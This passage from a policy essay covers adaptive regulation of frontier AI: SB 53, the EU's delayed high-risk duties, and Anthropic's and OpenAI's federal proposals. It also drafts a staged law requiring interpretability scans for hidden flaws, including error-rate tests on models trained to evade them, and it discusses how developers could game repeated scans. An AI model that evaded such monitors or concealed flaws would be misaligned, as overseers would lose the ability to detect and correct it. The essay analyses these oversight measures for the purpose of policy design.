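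In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) finds a related weakness in a federal plan that OpenAI published in June 2026. Under the plan, a company would write its own framework, report on it and decide what to leave out. Khan wants a fixed list of contents, a regulator that holds an unredacted copy, and someone to settle disputes about redactions. SB 53 goes part of the way by requiring companies to justify their redactions and keep the redacted material for five years, but they don't have to send it to anyone.

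Because a company has to follow its own framework, it also has a reason to keep the framework vague. The fine for breaking it is at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the full duties, so embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent.

Companies can revise their frameworks far faster than a legislature can revise a law. The changelog in Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, an average of about 34 days apart. But a company can weaken its rules as quickly as it strengthens them. SB 53 gives the company up to 30 days after a material change to publish it with a justification, so the public may learn of a weaker rule only after it is in use.

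### Duties tied to the state of the art

A law can require companies to match the best current methods without naming any. A recent example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. From 2 December 2026, it bans suppliers from selling AI systems that foreseeably produce realistic sexual images of people without their consent, unless the supplier has adequate safeguards. According to an explanatory passage, safeguards are adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

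The duty becomes stricter whenever someone develops a better safeguard, so a filter that satisfies the law in 2026 might not satisfy it in 2028. The supplier first decides whether its own safeguards are good enough, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

The requirement that safeguards work, as well as be up to date, would matter a great deal for interpretability. A law that required only a state-of-the-art scan would let a company comply by running the best available method and finding nothing, however weak that method was. But no company could comply if the law also required proof that the scan worked. An inspector can test an image generator by typing in requests and looking at the pictures, but has no comparable way to check for hidden deception.

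Companies might also hold back better methods to avoid raising the standard for themselves. The US Justice Department accused carmakers of something similar in 1969. Public research grants help because a university can improve the state of the art without the companies' agreement.

### Reviews and expiry dates

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of the models and developers it covers. This follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues that lawmakers should be able to change a threshold's metric as well as its value. But the review covers only who has duties under the law, not what those duties are. If researchers developed a reliable interpretability scan, the department would not have to consider whether companies should use it. The legislature can also ignore the recommendations, much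 as Congress left the Franklin Institute's boiler report unused.

An expiry date can put more pressure on lawmakers, depending on what happens if they do nothing. The EU has given the European Commission, its executive, five-year powers to amend details of the AI Act, the first starting in August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of these powers nine months before they end. The powers renew automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects at least three months before they end.

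Under a stricter expiry clause, a rule would lapse unless lawmakers renewed it. The earlier worked example shows when that helps. A repealable scanning rule was worth 34 − 24q over five years, where q is the chance that lawmakers fail to repeal it if the scan turns out to be useless. Suppose the rule instead expires after a year, and lawmakers fail to renew a useful one with probability r. They would lose four years of gains at 20 a year, in the 40% of cases where the scan works:

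34 − 0.4 × 80 × r = 34 − 32r

The expiry date is better only if r is less than three quarters of q, so a legislature that is equally bad at renewing and repealing laws would do better without one. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how gridlock can end good rules as well as preserve bad ones.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment sets out in advance what will happen if some condition is met. The condition might be a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, or the arrival of a reliable test. AI companies have made such commitments in their voluntary safety policies.

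The obvious weakness of a company's promise is that the company can rewrite it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that by moving to version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new version's basic principle. Anthropic (2026) also grades its own progress on its safety goals. In July it decided that its policy proposals for governments fulfilled one of them, a roadmap for policymakers. That seems fair, but Anthropic had also set the goal.

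Some flexibility is necessary, since a promise made in 2023 may require something that has since proved useless. A law can be flexible and still be firmer than a company's promise if lawmakers write the condition for changing a requirement and an independent body decides when that condition has been met.

### Europe's moving deadline

The EU's rules for high-risk AI are the largest real test of a law that adjusts. Under the AI Act of 2024, most duties were to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, and many of the national authorities that would enforce the duties were not ready.

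The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (November 2025) proposed linking the duties to the standards. The Commission would decide when companies had enough support to comply. The duties would begin six months after that decision for uses such as credit scoring, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. For regulated products, they would begin twelve months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest. Both deadlines would apply even if the support was still missing. The Commission's own guidelines could count as support, so it would have had a good deal of control over the timing.

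The regulation adopted in July 2026 dropped the link and made the proposal's two final dates the fixed start dates. Under the proposal, if the Commission had declared the support ready on 2 January 2027, the credit-scoring duties would have started on 2 July, five months earlier than under the adopted text. The adopted dates are later than those in the original Act by 16 months for uses such as credit scoring and by 12 months for regulated products.

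The case for delay is that without standards, companies would have to guess what compliance means and might pay for the wrong thing. The Commission estimated that the whole package of changes, of which the delay is one part, would save €297–433 million.

The EU's two data protection bodies were more sceptical. They accepted that some reasons for delay were "at least partially objective", according to a summary on the website of Romania's data protection authority, but worried about people's rights in the meantime. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they questioned whether a movable deadline gave companies enough legal certainty. Pingen notes in the legal journal eucrim that they asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original timetable for some duties, such as transparency.

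Fixing the dates dealt with the complaint about certainty and also improved the incentives. Under the Commission's proposal, a company that helped to write the standards could have postponed its duties by working slowly. With a fixed date, if the standards are late, the company has duties it doesn't know how to meet.

But lawmakers also postponed Article 13, which requires suppliers to make a system's output interpretable, and kept an exemption that the data protection bodies had criticised since 2021. The exemption covers high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. If a supplier sells one unit before then, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A supplier could therefore launch a system in November 2027 and stay exempt by not improving it. Only systems intended for public authorities have a deadline to comply,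 in August 2030. A law on scanning AI models should set a deadline for every model still in use.

The delay also makes the new deadlines less credible. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun. Companies that had counted on a postponement could therefore put off spending that others had already made to be ready on time.

### Anthropic's proposal and its critics

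Anthropic aimed its June 2026 framework mainly at the US federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The calculation threshold is a tenth of California's. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

Each developer would publish a risk report every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. The evaluator would get the unredacted report, access to the developer's most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. Anthropic doesn't specify whether this access would include weights or activations, which an evaluator would need to examine a model's internals. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best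 ones at random.

Anthropic also suggests a way for the agency to block dangerous models. The agency could act if required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the developer, stop further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

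To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to seek these remedies in court, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. The second restriction could backfire. If the agency's own scan found a hidden flaw that the developer and the evaluator had both missed, the agency could not block the model on that basis.

Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could begin with a lighter version and revisit it as models advance and evaluators gain experience. That is sensible while so few evaluators exist. But the framework has no test for when evaluators are ready and no date for the decision, so the lighter version could last indefinitely.

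OpenAI's plan would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator could not block a model. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so, as Khan points out, the requirement would be only as strong as the evaluator's staffing. Khan also warns that Congress might override state laws before the federal tests meant to replace them exist. Anthropic wants Congress to override state law only if the federal rules are at least as strong as its own framework. That would help, but even strong rules could depend on tests that nobody has built yet. In June 2026 Congress also had a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

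Critics accuse Anthropic of using regulation to serve itself. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* calls the company's approach a "regulatory capture scheme" and warns that only a few favoured companies would get the most advanced models. The framework's thresholds exempt small developers, which weakens the accusation. But a start-up that grew past the thresholds would face new costs just as it began to compete with the leaders. Khan makes the same point about OpenAI's plan.

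Anthropic's warnings have also hurt its business. On 12 June, days after it published the framework, the US Commerce Department required it to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Critics said the company's own warnings had contributed to the order. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count in which five of every 1,000 words from Anthropic in 2026 related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI.

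The order is also a reason to take the proposed limits on the agency seriously. A government that can restrict one company's models within days could use the same power to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic's framework would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and would let developers challenge its decisions quickly in court.

### A clause in three stages

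A law could move interpretability testing from disclosure to trial use and then to a binding duty, as methods meet the five conditions for a compulsory test. A draft clause for large developers might read:

1. From the day this law takes effect, a developer shall publish which methods it used to examine each new model's internals, or that it used none. It shall report how many alarms it investigated and how many were real, and shall run measurements on the model for approved outside researchers.
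2. Trial use begins when a method has found planted flaws, other teams have repeated the result, outside examiners can run it and its error rates are roughly known. It begins after 18 months in any case, with the best method available. An outside examiner shall then scan each new model before release and publish the result.
3. The duty begins when two different kinds of method have met set limits on their error rates, including on models trained to evade them. A developer shall not release a model if both methods raise an alarm, until it has removed the flaw or shown that an alarm was false.
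4. Approval of a method lapses after a year unless the method passes a new test on recent models. If fewer than two approved methods remain, the duty returns to trial use.
5. If the duty has not begun after four years, a developer shall satisfy independent assessors by other evidence that it can keep a model under control before releasing it.

An independent body would run the tests and publish the scores, and the regulator would have to start each stage within 60 days of a qualifying result.

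Suppose the testing body uses the limits suggested earlier for AI Forge, under which a method must catch at least 80% of planted flaws and wrongly flag no more than 1% of sound cases. With 100 flawed cases and 1,000 sound ones, the body would need a method to catch at least 87 flaws and raise no more than four false alarms to be 95% confident that it meets each limit. A smaller test, with 299 sound cases and no false alarms allowed, would cost less, but it would reject a good method with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.2% about 45% of the time. The larger test would reject the same method for false alarms about 5% of the time.

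Even a method that just meets these limits would be wrong in more than half of its alarms if only 1% of models were flawed. That is why the clause requires two alarms. If the two methods make independent mistakes, the share of double alarms that are right is

0.8² × 0.01 / (0.8² × 0.01 + 0.01² × 0.99) ≈ 0.98

The drawback is that both methods would catch the same flaw only 64% of the time. Methods that read the same activations may also make the same mistakes, in which case the 98% is too high.

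No current method would qualify for trial use on merit, so trial use would have to start through the 18-month deadline. Translating activations into text comes closest to qualifying, but other teams have not yet repeated its results, and its miss rate is unknown. Trial use can safely start on a fixed date because developers face no penalty for a bad result. Starting the duty on a fixed date would be riskier, since an unreliable scan could block sound models. The fallback after four years avoids this risk and still gives developers a reason to help the methods mature, because proving control by other evidence might be harder than passing a scan.

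### Ways to abuse the clause

A developer could keep adjusting a flawed model until it passed. Each version would have a 36% chance of avoiding a double alarm. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one of five versions passed would be

1 − 0.64⁵ ≈ 0.89

The law should therefore require developers to record every scan and keep the earlier versions, so that examiners can see what changed. Some tests should also stay secret until the developer has submitted its final version.

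A developer might also refuse to run the outside researchers' measurements and accept the fine. A $1 million cap on fines, as in California, would make that cheap. Fines that rise with global revenue and repeated violations, as Anthropic has proposed, would work better.

A regulator could abuse the clause by approving a poor method after a scandal to look tough, or by approving none for fear of blame. Published scores and fixed limits would make either decision easier to challenge in court. The limits will sometimes need to change, and Khan warns that the most technically capable companies can easily influence an agency that updates its own standards. American agencies normally have to invite public comment and give reasons before changing binding rules. That slow process suits changes to the limits, but approving a new method under existing limits could be much faster.

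The yearly retest is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened with steamboat safety guards, which officials defended long after they had failed in use. But a government could quietly end the duty by not paying for the retests. A fee on large developers would make the testing body less dependent on the annual budget.

Late examinations create a similar problem. If a developer may release its model whenever the examiner is late, the government can make the requirement ineffective by hiring too few examiners. But the same shortage would block new models if developers had to wait. One compromise is to let the developer release the model to a limited number of users after 60 days, if it gave the examiner full access from the start.

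No clause can stop a later legislature from postponing the requirement, as the EU did six days before the deadline. But by then the testing body would have been publishing scores for several years, so legislators could not justify a delay by claiming that nobody knew how well the methods worked.
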